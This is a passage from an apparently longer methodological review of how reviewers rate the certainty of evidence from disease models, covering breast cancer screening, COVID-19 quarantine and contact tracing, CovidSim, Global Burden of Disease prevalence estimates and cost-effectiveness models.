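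The exclusion was reasonable, but the reviewers describe it as a response to the result, whereas Brozek and colleagues advise setting the grounds for exclusion in advance. It also removed the only estimate from outside CISNET. The range of 30 to 51 comes from two studies, both of which used the consortium's Erasmus model, one alone and the other with five others.

### How every estimate came to be rated very low

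Canelo-Aybar and colleagues rated the certainty of all the modelled estimates as very low. They started from the rating of the least certain body of evidence among the models' main inputs, which is a version of the input limit.

The reviewers were concerned about two inputs. The first was the sensitivity of mammography (the share of cancers it detects), which came from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American registries that included women outside the age groups in question and followed them for only a year. The second was the effect of treatment, which came from a pooled analysis of trial patients without a formal assessment of risk of bias. The modellers' poor reporting also made it hard to judge how they had built the models. The reviewers set the starting level of certainty at low.

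Indirectness was also a concern, because most of the models relied on American data. American women often arrange their own mammograms and may bring them forward or put them off, whereas organised European programmes invite women at fixed intervals. Some of the studies also reported little sensitivity analysis. The final certainty rating was very low.

Parts of this procedure are open to question. A note to the reviewers' results describes the inputs as having "low to very low certainty". Under a strict input limit, the rating would start at very low if any of the worst inputs influenced the output, but the reviewers had little sensitivity analysis with which to identify the influential inputs. They may also have counted some faults twice, because the mismatch between the women in the registries and the review's age groups helped set the starting level, and the use of American data then counted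 under indirectness. The starting level made no difference here, because the final rating was very low, the bottom of the scale.

The uniform rating also hides differences between the outputs. Overdiagnosis depends on how many tumours would never have progressed, which nobody can observe. False positives depend mostly on how many mammograms women have and how often radiologists call healthy women back, and registries record both. In one American study of women aged 50 to 69, the chance of a false positive over ten years was about 55% with yearly screening and 35% with screening every two years.

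The reviewers' choice of target explains some of this. They rated their certainty that each effect was trivial, small, medium or large. American recall rates are a poor guide to the size of the effect in Europe, because organised programmes there recall fewer women. If the reviewers had asked only whether screening every year causes more false positives than screening every two years, a higher rating would have been easy to defend.

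Despite the ratings, they concluded that the balance probably favours screening women aged 50 to 69 every two years. They expected guideline panels to make conditional rather than strong recommendations.

### The ISPOR-AMCP-NPC questionnaire

The reviewers based their judgements of risk of bias and indirectness on a questionnaire from ISPOR (an international society for health economics and outcomes research), the Academy of Managed Care Pharmacy and the National Pharmaceutical Council. Caro, Eddy and Kan (2014) present it in *Questionnaire to Assess Relevance and Credibility of Modeling Studies for Informing Health* as a tool for people who must decide whether to cover a new treatment. They note that many such people distrust models, partly because models are complex and need assumptions, and partly because interested parties pay for them.

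The questions fall into two groups, relevance and credibility. The abstract of a companion questionnaire for observational studies, which appears in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *ISPOR-AMCP-NPC Good Practice Task Force Reports* (2014), defines both terms. Relevance is how far the findings, if accurate, apply to the decision maker's setting, and credibility is how far they accurately answer the study's own question. Relevance is close to GRADE's indirectness, and credibility informs the judgment about risk of bias.

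Reviewers can answer most of the questions with a yes or no, and "helper questions" supply more detail. Some answers trigger a "fatal flaw" warning, which means nobody should base a decision on the model. The version adapted for *The impact of pancreatic cancer screening on life expectancy* has seven headings: validation, study design, data sources, analysis, reporting, interpretation and conflict of interest.

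Several of these headings don't fit GRADE well, because Brozek and colleagues treat reporting and input data separately from credibility. A conflict of interest is a reason to check more carefully for bias, but it isn't an error in the output. A rater therefore has to select the relevant answers.

A "no" may also mean only that the modellers did not report something. *Is there a place for sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* assessed models of bowel cancer screening under similar headings and found that validation was the weakest area. Hardly any modellers documented checks that their equations and code were correct, and most published no technical documentation.

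A rater with complete answers to a checklist must still make the main judgements: how far the model's output is wrong, whether the error is large enough to change a decision, and how many levels to subtract. For example, a checklist can show that a team did not compare its model with independent data, but not how much error resulted. It also gives one set of answers for a whole model, while GRADE rates each output separately. This difference matters because a breast cancer model may be much better at predicting false positives than overdiagnosis.

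Two teams can also justify opposite assumptions, such as that some invasive cancers never progress or that they all do. If both teams explain their choice and cite evidence, both earn a "yes", although their estimates of overdiagnosis may differ widely.

The checklists rest largely on expert opinion. Egger and colleagues found 20 articles proposing criteria for judging modelling studies, and most offered advice on good practice that a task force had agreed on or that came from a literature review. This advice may be sound, but agreement about good practice does not show that models that do better on the checklists make better predictions.

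### The US recommendation to start at 40

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of volunteers, used modelling in a much more prominent decision. In 2016 it recommended mammograms every two years from age 50 to 74 and left women in their forties to decide individually. Its *Screening for Breast Cancer* (2024) lowered the starting age for routine screening to 40.

No new study had compared screened with unscreened women, and no trial had ever compared starting ages. In the older trials, pooled for the 2016 recommendation, the relative risk of death from breast cancer with screening was 0.88 for women aged 39 to 49 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.00). This suggests that screening at that age helps, but it doesn't show how much a lifetime programme would gain by starting ten years earlier.

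The Task Force commissioned six CISNET teams to estimate that gain. In *Collaborative Modeling to Compare Different Breast Cancer Screening Strategies*, Trentham-Dietz, Chapman and colleagues simulated American women born in 1980 under 36 strategies, which differed in starting age, stopping age, interval and type of mammogram. The table shows what starting at 40 instead of 50 added per 1,000 women in each model, with screening every two years until 74. These estimates are for digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that combines several X-ray views into image slices.

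| Model | Extra mammograms | Extra deaths averted | Extra false positives | Extra overdiagnosed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana-Farber | 4,936 | 1.4 | 506 | 1 |
| Erasmus | 4,895 | 1.3 | 502 | 2 |
| Georgetown-Einstein | 4,924 | 3.2 | 504 | 0 |
| MD Anderson | 4,870 | 1.5 | 493 | 3 |
| Stanford | 4,920 | 1.2 | 505 | Not estimated |
| Wisconsin-Harvard | 4,850 | 0.9 | 499 | 4 |

The median estimates were 1.3 extra deaths averted, 503 extra false positives and 2 extra overdiagnosed cancers. Four of the teams also ran their models for Black women, who are about 40% more likely than White women to die of breast cancer, and found a median of 1.8 extra deaths averted.

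The Task Force concluded "with moderate certainty" that screening every two years from age 40 to 74 has a moderate net benefit. This doesn't contradict the very low ratings from the European reviewers, who used GRADE to rate the modelled difference between screening intervals separately for each outcome. The Task Force used its own scale to rate the overall balance of benefit and harm, for which it also had trials. It did not rate the certainty of the modelled figures separately.

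The US Preventive Services Task Force limits when it uses models instead of rating each output. According to its *Procedure Manual Section 5. Modeling*, a model may combine evidence that is already sufficient, but it should not fill a gap in the chain of evidence linking a preventive service to better health. Breast cancer screening qualifies for modeling because trials have shown that it reduces deaths. *Use of Decision Models in the Development of Evidence-Based Clinical Preventive Services* dates this approach to 2014 and 2015 and lists the ages at which to start and stop screening among the questions that models can help answer.

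The rule affected the Task Force's conclusions about older women and Black women. The models estimated that continuing screening every two years from age 74 to 79 would avert another 0.8 deaths per 1,000 women. But no trial had enrolled women of 75 or over, and an analysis of Medicare records from more than a million women, designed to imitate a trial, found no reduction in deaths among women screened at 75 to 84. The Task Force called the evidence insufficient. In the models, yearly screening for Black women narrowed the gap in death rates, but the Task Force recommended screening every two years for everyone because no trial or observational study had shown that yearly screening saves more lives in any group.

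### Objections, and a different answer in Canada

Some commenters on the Task Force's 2023 draft disagreed with routine screening for women in their forties. They questioned the evidence for it or argued that the draft played down the harms. The American Academy of Family Physicians still supported the 2016 advice when the final version came out.

The Task Force replied that it uses models only to complement trials that already show a benefit. It had already concluded that the benefits of screening women in their forties outweigh the harms. Since then, breast cancer had become more common in younger women, and the models had shown a larger benefit.

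The reply answers the charge that a model replaced trials, but it is less convincing as an account of what changed, because the two new lines of evidence overlap. The rise in breast cancer is an input to the models. Trentham-Dietz and colleagues attribute the notably higher gain in life-years from starting screening at 40 or 45 to an increase in incidence among women in their forties, from 154.1 to 160.5 cases per 100,000 between 1999 and 2018. Treating the rise in cases and the higher modelled benefit as separate reasons for earlier screening therefore counts part of the same evidence twice.

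Whether 1.3 extra deaths averted justify 503 false positives depends on the panel's values and on the model. The median figures give about 390 false positives per death averted, while the Georgetown-Einstein model gives 158 and the Wisconsin-Harvard model 554. If a panel would accept at most 300, only the Georgetown-Einstein model would support starting at 40. If it would accept 600, all six models would. GRADE raters would therefore need to know the panel's threshold before judging whether the models' results are inconsistent.

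Canada's task force kept to its earlier position. *Examining breast cancer screening recommendations in Canada* reports that in 2018 it recommended screening every two to three years from age 50 to 74. According to *Earlier screening, better outcomes*, the task force's 2024 draft recommendations still cited insufficient evidence for routine screening of average-risk women in their forties, and advised them to discuss the benefits and risks with a health professional first. Modelling was available in Canada, where researchers had been running a version of the Wisconsin model for years. Two national panels can review much the same trials and still give different advice if they disagree about how much weight to give a modelled benefit or how many false alarms are acceptable.

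### What agreement between related models is worth

Trentham-Dietz and colleagues list "6 independent modeling teams with consistent results" among the strengths of their analysis. The teams worked separately but used a common set of inputs, including breast density, mammography accuracy, treatment effects and deaths from other causes. Five of the six also used the same approach to estimate how many cancers would occur without screening.

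The models' false positives differ by less than 3% because each model applied the same registry data on false positives to almost the same number of mammograms. Dividing each model's extra false positives by its extra mammograms gives between 10.1% and 10.3% for all six. If the registry data overstate the rate for women in their forties, all six results are too high by about the same proportion.

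Deaths averted are a better test, because the models differ in how they link early detection to survival. In the Dana-Farber and Georgetown-Einstein models, screening helps only if it finds the cancer at an earlier stage. The Erasmus, Stanford and Wisconsin-Harvard models also allow a benefit from finding it earlier within the same stage. All six models still show a gain from starting at 40, though its size varies more than threefold. This agreement is some evidence that the direction of the result does not depend on one team's choice of structure.

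The models differ most on overdiagnosis. For screening every two years from age 40 to 74, estimates range from 4 to 37 overdiagnosed cases per 1,000 women. Three of the five models that estimated overdiagnosis projected more overdiagnosed cancers than deaths averted under every strategy. In the versions that Canelo-Aybar and colleagues reviewed, only the MD Anderson and Wisconsin-Harvard models included the assumption that some invasive cancers never progress. Those two models also gave the most extra overdiagnosis in the 2024 table, as one would expect if they still included it.

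A simple calculation shows how much six related models can add. Suppose that each model's estimate of deaths averted contains two independent errors, one from the shared inputs, with standard deviation *s*, and one from the model's own structure, with standard deviation *m*. The error in the average of *n* models then has this standard deviation:

√(*s*² + *m*²/*n*)

If *s* and *m* are both 0.5 deaths per 1,000, the figure is 0.71 for one model and 0.54 for the average of six. Even averaging a hundred models would not bring it below 0.5. The spread between the models reflects only *m*, so treating the range of results as the full uncertainty leaves out the shared error. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the structural errors are independent, and teams that meet and publish together may make similar choices.

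The same problem affects the European review, where it is harder to spot. The Wisconsin model contributed to five of the 11 studies, alone or as part of a group. The German model came from outside CISNET but took the sensitivity of mammography from the same American registries. Counting studies, or even distinct model structures, would overstate the amount of independent evidence.

Agreement between the CISNET models should therefore raise confidence that a result holds when the model structure changes, but not confidence in the inputs the models share. This fits GRADE's rules, under which consistent results prevent a downgrade for inconsistency but do not raise the rating. A stronger test would use a model with a different structure and different data. *Effect of Breast Screening Regimen on Breast Cancer Outcomes* took a step towards this by replacing the Wisconsin model with OncoSim-Breast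 to examine the screening schedule in the US draft. Such a comparison adds more if the new model's figures for test accuracy and treatment effects also come from new sources.

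## Models of quarantine and contact tracing in the COVID-19 pandemic

When the World Health Organization asked for a review of the evidence on quarantine in February 2020, doctors had known about COVID-19 for little more than a month. The teams that modelled breast screening, by contrast, had decades of registry data and trials that had already shown a benefit. Nobody could ethically assign people to quarantine at random, and the only studies of its effect on COVID-19 were models. Over the next three years, groups of reviewers judged such models by different rules, and their ratings ranged from very low to high.

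### The Cochrane review of quarantine

Nussbaumer-Streit, Mayr and colleagues (2020) reviewed 29 studies, 25 of which were models, in *Quarantine alone or in combination with other public health measures to control COVID-19*. Ten of the models simulated COVID-19. The other 15 models and four observational studies of 178,122 people dealt with SARS and MERS, diseases caused by related coronaviruses. Quarantine here means restricting the movement of healthy people who may have caught the virus, while isolation means separating people who are already ill.

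The reviewers started modelling studies at high certainty and cited the guidance by Brozek and colleagues, which was published in final form a year later. The final version sets no starting level. The reviewers judged each model's quality by asking whether the risk of infection changed with the number of infectious people, whether the modellers had tested the uncertainty in key inputs and assumptions, and whether the results included the change in the burden of infection. They had no or minor concerns about eight models, moderate concerns about ten and major concerns about seven.

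A model can pass all three tests even if its inputs are wrong, and in early 2020 the inputs were the main problem. The COVID-19 models assumed reproduction numbers (the average number of people each case infects) from 0.5 to 7.2. Imperial College's model assumed that people become infectious 12 hours before symptoms start, while a model of Hubei province assumed no spread before symptoms. The reviewers point out that nobody knew how long people without symptoms were infectious or how many infections went undetected, and that both inputs substantially affected the results. Under the input limit, this uncertainty alone could have kept the certainty of the models' results low or very low.

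The reviewers reached similar ratings differently. Ryan, Mazingisa and Wiysonge (2020), in *Cochrane corner*, explain that the certainty of evidence for most outcomes was downgraded to low because of study limitations and because some of the evidence came from SARS. Downgrading one level for each reason would explain the drop from high. The reviewers rated the evidence for two findings as very low certainty: that early quarantine saves more money, and that quarantining travellers has only a small effect. The evidence for both came entirely from SARS, and many SARS models assumed that people become infectious only when symptoms start, which is not true of COVID-19.

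Cochrane's *Does quarantine, alone or in combination with other public health measures, control coronavirus (COVID-19)?* reports that the reviewers updated their work in September 2020. The table compares the two versions. Its last three rows compare quarantining people who had been in contact with a case against taking no measures.

| | April 2020 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 29 | 51 |
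| Models | 25 | 43 |
| Models of COVID-19 | 10 | 28 |
| Observational studies of COVID-19 | 0 | 4 |
| Cases averted | 44% to 81% | 44% to 96% |
| Deaths averted | 31% to 63% | 31% to 76% |
| Certainty | Low | Low |

The additional studies widened the range of estimates but did not change the certainty of the evidence. The four new observational studies covered 6,064 people but had no comparison group without quarantine. The share of models that raised major concerns barely changed, going from 28% to 30%. Nussbaumer-Streit told Cochrane that the evidence was still limited because most of the COVID-19 studies were models. The reviewers now thought that quarantining travellers might have a larger effect for COVID-19 than for SARS, though the certainty was still very low. They also added to their conclusions that the size of quarantine's benefit was uncertain.

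Both versions stress that every model found a benefit. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most such models assume that quarantined people infect fewer others, which makes quarantine almost certain to reduce cases. In one model of Wuhan, the modellers assumed that isolation and quarantine would halve people's contacts, and the modelled number of confirmed cases fell by 44%. The model estimates how much halving contacts would reduce cases, but it provides no evidence that quarantine would halve contacts.

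The choice of comparison also matters. A model of the cruise ship Diamond Princess estimated that removing confirmed cases and confining passengers to their cabins prevented 2,307 infections, or 67%. The modellers added that evacuating everyone early would have prevented more. The 67% figure compares the measures on board with doing nothing, so a health authority could not use a rating of that figure to choose between those measures and early evacuation, which was also available.

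### The British societies' refusal to rate

The British infection societies reviewed 55 articles, five of them modelling studies, to find out whether people without symptoms pass on the virus and how likely they are to do so compared with people who have symptoms. The societies gave the models no overall GRADE rating, for the sound reason that Brozek and colleagues had not validated their approach to rating models.

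*Presymptomatic, asymptomatic and post-symptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2* explains why the societies still rated all of the models down by at least one level for indirectness. Modellers have to infer how infections differ between the contacts of people with and without symptoms, while epidemiologists can compare actual infections in the two groups. This use of indirectness is broader than Brozek and colleagues intended, because it applies even to a model whose inputs and outputs match the question. Because the deduction is automatic, it works more like a lower starting level for modelling studies.

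They also found mismatches that fit the usual meaning of indirectness. One model put people with no symptoms and people with mild symptoms in the same group. Another compared infections that health authorities had recorded with those they had missed, and assumed that the missed ones had milder symptoms.

The societies did not assess the quality of individual models, but they called the evidence from four models "inconsistent" and the evidence from the fifth "weak". One of the four estimated that unrecorded infections carried 0.42 to 0.55 times the transmission risk of recorded ones. A second estimated the risk from people without symptoms at 0.81 times the risk from people with symptoms, and a third found almost no difference in risk between severe cases and cases with mild or no symptoms. Some of this inconsistency may arise because no two of these models divided infections into the same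 groups.

The fifth model estimated how many people someone without symptoms would infect in indoor spaces. For a restaurant before lockdown, the estimates were 5.35 people with mechanical ventilation and 47.3 with natural ventilation. The modellers gave no measure of precision for either estimate.

The guidance therefore gives a verdict on the models without fully explaining how the societies reached it. The societies avoided false precision by declining to give a GRADE rating, but they still had to decide how much weight to give the models, and they made part of that decision informally.

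### High certainty for contact tracing

*Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* (Juneau, Briand and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 observational studies and 18 models. Contact tracing means finding the people whom a new case may have infected and asking them to quarantine. The reviewers took their rating method from the Cochrane review, including its high starting level and three quality questions, and the two reviews shared an author. They rated the certainty of the observational evidence as very low and that of the modelled evidence as high.

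The high rating applies to the finding that contact tracing *could* stop the spread of COVID-19 if it is prompt and thorough and if quarantine works. Peak and colleagues showed how much depends on those conditions by running their model with one optimistic and one pessimistic set of assumptions.

| | Optimistic setting | Pessimistic setting |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts traced | 90% | 50% |
| Delay in tracing | Half a day | 2 days |
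| Cut in infectiousness from quarantine | 75% | 25% |
| Cut in infectiousness from isolation | 90% | 50% |
| Resulting reproduction number | 0.49 to 0.57 | Above 1 |

An epidemic shrinks when its reproduction number is below 1. In the optimistic setting, the reproduction number fell from 2.2 to about 0.5. In the pessimistic setting, the epidemic kept growing even when the reproduction number started at 1.5.

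A much simpler formula than Peak and colleagues' model shows why. If *R*₀ is the reproduction number without tracing, and if delays and the isolation of cases are left out, then:

reproduction number = *R*₀ × (1 − share of contacts traced × cut in infectiousness)

If tracing reaches 90% of contacts and quarantine cuts their infectiousness by 75%, the reproduction number falls from 2.2 to 2.2 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.75), or about 0.7. With the pessimistic values of 50% and 25%, it falls only to 2.2 × (1 − 0.50 × 0.25), or about 1.9. If quarantine cuts infectiousness by only 25%, even tracing every contact leaves the reproduction number at 1.65. The conclusion about whether tracing can stop an epidemic therefore follows almost directly from the modeller's inputs.

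Juneau and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers to interpret the high rating with caution. Their paper contains evidence that real programmes often fell short of the models' optimistic assumptions. Four of the five models they examined most closely assumed that isolation and quarantine prevent all further transmission, but in Shenzhen 11.2% of household contacts became infected. In a pilot programme in Sheffield, two thirds of the people whom tracers reached did not fully cooperate. In another model in the review, even perfect tracing failed if testing took three days or more, and one American drive-through service that sent its tests to an outside laboratory waited a median of 9.21 days for results.

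A health department needs to know what its own tracing programme would achieve, and a model that estimates this uses these figures as inputs. The output is highly sensitive to them, and the evidence for them is poor or varies from place to place, so the input limit would rule out a high certainty rating.

The reviewers were also able to judge the 18 models consistent with one another because they counted how many supported the conditional finding. One American model estimated that the highest possible level of tracing at the peak of the epidemic would reduce cases nationwide by only 10%, and its modellers considered tracing marginally effective. A British model estimated that tracing all contacts would cut the reproduction number from 3 to 0.18, assuming that tracers reach all those contacts before they infect anyone else. If the reviewers had rated the evidence for the size of the effect,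 they would have had to explain this difference or lower the certainty.

### A model rated by its own makers

Reviewers often lack the details they need to rate other people's models. In *Comparing SARS-CoV-2 testing positivity rates and COVID-19 impact among different isolation strategies*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built their own model for the World Health Organization and rated it with criteria adapted from the 2021 guidance. They asked whether people with COVID-19 could safely leave isolation after 5 days instead of 10.

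No study had measured how many people ended up in hospital because somebody left isolation early. Gao and colleagues therefore reviewed 15 studies of how long patients continue to test positive, and multiplied:

hospitalisations per 10,000 patients = 10,000 × share still positive × 0.96 × 0.0414

The third number is the reproduction number, and the fourth is the share of infected people who need hospital care. On day 5, 52.3% of patients still had a positive rapid test, which gives 208 hospitalisations among the people they go on to infect. The table shows the results per 10,000 patients, with the modellers' 95% uncertainty intervals.

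| Patients | Positive on day 5 | Hospitalisations, 5 days | Hospitalisations, 10 days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.3% | 208 | 85 | 123 (74 to 182) |
| Without symptoms | 27.1% | 108 | 85 | 23 (14 to 33) |
| With symptoms | 68.1% | 271 | 85 | 186 (113 to 276) |

Gao and colleagues rated the certainty of all these differences as very low. In their tables, they explain the rating by the moderate certainty of the model's inputs and the indirectness of the evidence. Since the rating started at moderate, they must have lowered it two levels for indirectness. A positive test is a proxy for being infectious, and the model takes two more steps to get from there to hospitalisation. In their discussion, however, they attribute the very low rating to uncertainty about the inputs, particularly the reproduction number and the hospitalisation rate. A second rater could not tell from these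 explanations how much each problem contributed.

Gao and colleagues gave a higher rating, moderate certainty, to another estimate from the same model: the average stay in isolation would be 7 days instead of 10 if patients could leave as soon as they tested negative. This estimate depends on test results and requires no assumption about who infects whom. Rating outputs separately shows decision makers which results are more reliable, whereas the European breast screening reviewers had given every modelled estimate the same rating.

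The model is simple enough for readers to check, and a check reveals two weaknesses. The first is that the uncertainty intervals are too narrow, because they leave out uncertainty about the share still positive on day 10. With that share held fixed, multiplying the lowest reproduction number by the lowest hospitalisation rate, and the highest by the highest, reproduces the published limits of 74 and 182 exactly. But the share was estimated at 21.5% from three studies, with a confidence interval from 0% to 64.1%.

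The second weakness is that the model applies the same 21.5% to patients with and without symptoms, so every row has 85 hospitalisations after 10 days. Patients without symptoms were less likely to test positive on every day from 5 to 9, so the share of them testing positive on day 10 was probably lower too. If it were 10%, for example, leaving isolation early would cause 68 extra hospitalisations per 10,000 instead of 23.

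The World Health Organization's panel used the results to recommend 5 days of isolation for people without symptoms and 10 days for people with them. Gao and colleagues defend using very uncertain evidence for such a decision. Studies that tested both groups consistently found fewer positive results among people without symptoms, so they are more confident that shorter isolation does less harm in this group than they are about the number of hospitalisations. That comparison probably still holds after the day-10 figure is corrected, but the claim that the harm is very small may not.

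Gao and colleagues ran a more complex microsimulation as a check. With 5-day isolation, it gave 183 to 185 extra hospitalisations and 63 to 68 extra deaths per 10,000. They describe these results as similar to those of the simple model. This is true of hospitalisations among patients with symptoms, but the simple model gave only 41 extra deaths for that group and 27 for all patients. Both models used the same data on positive tests, so their agreement cannot show whether those data are right.

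### Which inputs drove CovidSim

Imperial College's CovidSim has far more inputs than the isolation model. It simulates individuals in households, schools, universities and workplaces, and its results helped shift the British government towards suppressing the virus in March 2020. The Royal Society's pandemic modelling group commissioned a team of Dutch, British and Polish researchers, including Edeling and Crommelin, to test how sensitive the model's predictions were to its inputs.

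The team counted 940 inputs, many of which had no role in simulating COVID-19, such as those for vaccination. Imperial's modellers helped the team decide which ones to examine. The team tried 60 in exploratory runs and kept 19 for the final analysis. They gave each a range based on data or expert knowledge, treated every value in the range as equally likely, and ran the model about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

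In both scenarios, the government isolates cases and quarantines their households throughout. It also closes schools and imposes social distancing when weekly intensive care admissions exceed one threshold, and lifts both measures when admissions fall below a lower one. The first scenario has a reproduction number of 2.4, and these measures start at 60 admissions and end at 15. The second has a reproduction number of 2.6, and they start at 400 and end at 300.

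Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths in the first scenario and two thirds in the second: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before case isolation begins, and how much distancing reduces contacts outside the home, school and work. The time to becoming infectious mattered mainly in the early weeks. The other two inputs describe policy and behaviour, so better knowledge of the virus would not have removed most of the uncertainty.

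To measure how far the model magnified uncertainty, the team divided the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean and compared the averages:

amplification = average relative spread of outputs ÷ average relative spread of inputs

The result was about 3 in the first scenario and 2 in the second. So if the inputs typically varied by 10% around their means, predicted deaths in the first scenario would vary by about 30%. The mean prediction in that scenario was almost double the number of deaths that the code gave with its original inputs, and some unlikely combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many. These results depend on the ranges that the team chose, partly by judgement.

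This analysis lets a GRADE rater apply the input limit, because it reduces 940 inputs to a handful whose evidence the rater could examine. One of them, the effect of distancing on contacts, had to be assumed in March 2020 because Britain had not yet tried the policy. A rater could hardly have rated the certainty of the predicted number of deaths above low.

The Cochrane reviewers had nevertheless placed Imperial's study among the eight models about which they had no or only minor concerns. One of their three questions was whether the modellers had analysed uncertainty in key inputs. Imperial's report gave results for several reproduction numbers and thresholds, but modellers could get a "yes" without testing every input that mattered.

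### Forecasts and conditional scenarios

A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, while a *conditional scenario* is a claim about what would happen under stated conditions, such as a government taking no action. Researchers can check a forecast against what happens, but they can check a scenario only against events in a place where its conditions held, or nearly held.

Many of the best-known pandemic figures were for scenarios that never occurred. One model in the Cochrane review estimated that South Korea would have nearly 5 million cases without any measures, and another estimated more than 800 million in China outside Hubei. Both countries took strong measures and recorded far fewer cases in the first wave. The low counts do not refute these estimates, which assumed no measures, or confirm them, since something other than the measures might have kept the numbers down.

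Events can sometimes test a scenario even when its conditions were not met. The Wuhan model of the effect of halving contacts used data up to 20 January 2020 and gave an estimate of 7,723 confirmed cases in the city by the end of the month if nobody acted. The authorities quarantined the city on 23 January, which should have lowered the number if it had any effect. Wuhan still had about 9,000 cases, some 17% more than the estimate. Either the model underestimated the spread or doctors began to confirm a larger share of infections.

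The team that tested CovidSim compared its predictions with recorded deaths in Britain. Neither scenario's range of predictions matched the recorded deaths well, and the first scenario's was clearly too low. British policy only resembled the modelled rules, which may explain part of the gap. But deaths also began to rise earlier than in either scenario, which suggests that the epidemic had started sooner than the modellers assumed. Later differences in policy cannot explain that error. The team also stresses that Imperial's modellers never claimed that their figures would match deaths in the coming months. The modellers mainly concluded that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous, and neither conclusion depended on an accurate count of deaths.

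A good match with later events can also mislead. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes a model that Cornell University used in the summer of 2020. The model could produce the course that infections took over the following academic year, but its predictions were sensitive to several inputs that nobody had accurately measured among students when the university had to decide. The modellers ran 2,000 combinations of plausible values to see how widely the results varied. When a model can produce many different outcomes, finding the real one among them is weak evidence that its users could have predicted it.

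Under GRADE, evidence from a model is indirect when the scenario's conditions differ from the decision maker's situation. A city that expects to trace half of its contacts within two days is close to Peak and colleagues' pessimistic setting, so their optimistic result is indirect evidence for that city, even if the model has no faults.

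## Disease-burden and cost-effectiveness models

The pandemic models estimated what would happen under a given policy. A disease-burden model estimates something that researchers could in principle measure directly, such as the share of a country's people who have back pain, for the many places and years in which nobody has measured it. The best-known estimates come from the Global Burden of Disease Study (GBD). Its 2019 edition covers 204 countries and territories for every year from 1990 to 2019, and health authorities may use it to decide where to spend money.

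### Back pain, neck pain and knee arthritis in five countries

Muñoz Laguna, Puhan and colleagues (2023), in *Certainty of the Global Burden of Disease 2019 Modelled Prevalence Estimates*, applied the 2021 GRADE guidance to estimates for three painful conditions in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Spain and Switzerland. They chose these countries partly because a preliminary search had found some local data. They identified 72 studies for the five countries in the GBD's list of sources, including an Austrian study misclassified as Australian.

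The table gives the certainty rating for each estimate of prevalence (the share of people with the condition) and, in brackets, the number of local studies the estimate is based on.

| Country | Low back pain | Neck pain | Knee osteoarthritis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Low (12) | Very low (0) | Very low (0) |
| Brazil | Low (10) | Low (1) | Very low (0) |
| Canada | Low (7) | Very low (0) | Low (1) |
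| Spain | Low (19) | Very low (1) | Low (2) |
| Switzerland | Very low (19) | Very low (0) | Very low (0) |

All five countries had their own data on back pain, but only two had any on neck pain and only two on knee osteoarthritis. Many of the 72 studies were also weak. In 49, the researchers did not specify which part of the body they meant, and in 47 they used a questionnaire of unknown reliability or validity. Australian surveys put the 12-month prevalence of back pain anywhere from 2.9% to 54.8%. In a Swiss household survey, 35.8% of people reported back pain in the past 12 months, and a year later 44.8% reported it in the past four weeks. Anyone with pain in the past four weeks has also had it in the past 12 months, so the rise probably reflects a change in the question more than a change in people's health.

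Muñoz Laguna and colleagues started all 15 estimates at high certainty and lowered each to low. They took off one level because of doubts about how the GBD's modellers had conceived and structured the disease models, and another because the inputs were uncertain and possibly incomplete. Six estimates lost a further level for indirectness because there was no study from the country concerned. Two lost a further level for inconsistency because they changed over time for no clear reason. In Switzerland, for instance, the estimated prevalence of back pain fell from 19.1% in 2016 to 15.0% in 2019, although the GBD listed no Swiss study from those years. Seven estimates were finally rated low and eight very low, and they summarised these ratings as "low" in the abstract.

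Muñoz Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully assess the models' credibility or identify which inputs the estimates were sensitive to. They therefore could not apply the input limit, and their decision to rate every estimate down two levels is closer to a general judgement about the GBD's methods than to a finding about a particular estimate, such as the one for knee osteoarthritis in Canada. Their test for inconsistency also differs from the one in the guidance. Under the guidance, a single model's output is inconsistent if the studies behind an input disagree without explanation. By that test, the gap between 2.9% and 54.8% in Australia deserved at least as much attention as the fall in Switzerland, although different definitions of back pain must account for some of the gap.

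### How a complete table hides missing data

The GBD gives 150 yearly estimates of neck pain for these five countries over 30 years, supported by two local studies. The GBD's modellers fill the gaps with data from neighbouring countries and with covariates, which are national characteristics that help predict how common a disease is. This is a reasonable way to make an estimate, but readers of the finished table cannot tell which numbers rest on local measurements.

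Muñoz Laguna and colleagues did not find the wider uncertainty intervals that one would expect where data are missing. Australia had no study of knee osteoarthritis, and its estimates ran from 5.4% to 8.3% over the period, with uncertainty limits of 4.6% and 9.5%. Spain had two studies, and its estimates ran from 5.8% to 8.4%, with limits of 5.0% and 9.6%. The raters did not downgrade either country's estimates for imprecision because they judged the intervals to be narrow. But if intervals are equally wide with and without data, their width indicates little about how much is known, so narrow intervals are a poor reason not to downgrade.

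Missing local data therefore lowered an estimate's rating only in the indirectness domain, and a single local study was enough to avoid the downgrade. Spain's only study of neck pain counted as local data even though it used a regional sample, had a response rate of 38% and did not define the boundaries of the neck.

A country with a zero in the table, meaning "no local study", may still have contributed data, because the GBD also used insurance claims and some other surveys that the team could not trace. But an earlier study found that the GBD has more and better data for richer countries, so these five countries may be close to the best case.

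### A scheme for economic models

A cost-effectiveness model estimates costs as well as health effects. Its usual output is the extra cost of a programme divided by the extra health it produces, often measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in poorer health. Some modellers instead count disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted, the years of healthy life that the programme saves.

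*Economic evaluation of physical activity mass media campaigns across the globe*, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization, found only five models. The reviewers rated them with a scheme of their own, scoring each model as poor, fair or good on five domains: reporting quality, certainty of the inputs, credibility of the model, certainty of the outputs, and directness. They used these scores to reach an overall level on GRADE's four-step scale.

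| Campaign | Result in 2020 US dollars | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-week walking campaign, United States | 20,099 per QALY | Low |
| Six-week campaign, Australia | Saves money | Low |
| Pedometer programme, Ghent, Belgium | Saves money | Low |
| Hypothetical campaign, Italy | 21,713 per DALY averted | Very low |
| Hypothetical campaign for phone apps, New Zealand | 130,740 per QALY | Very low |

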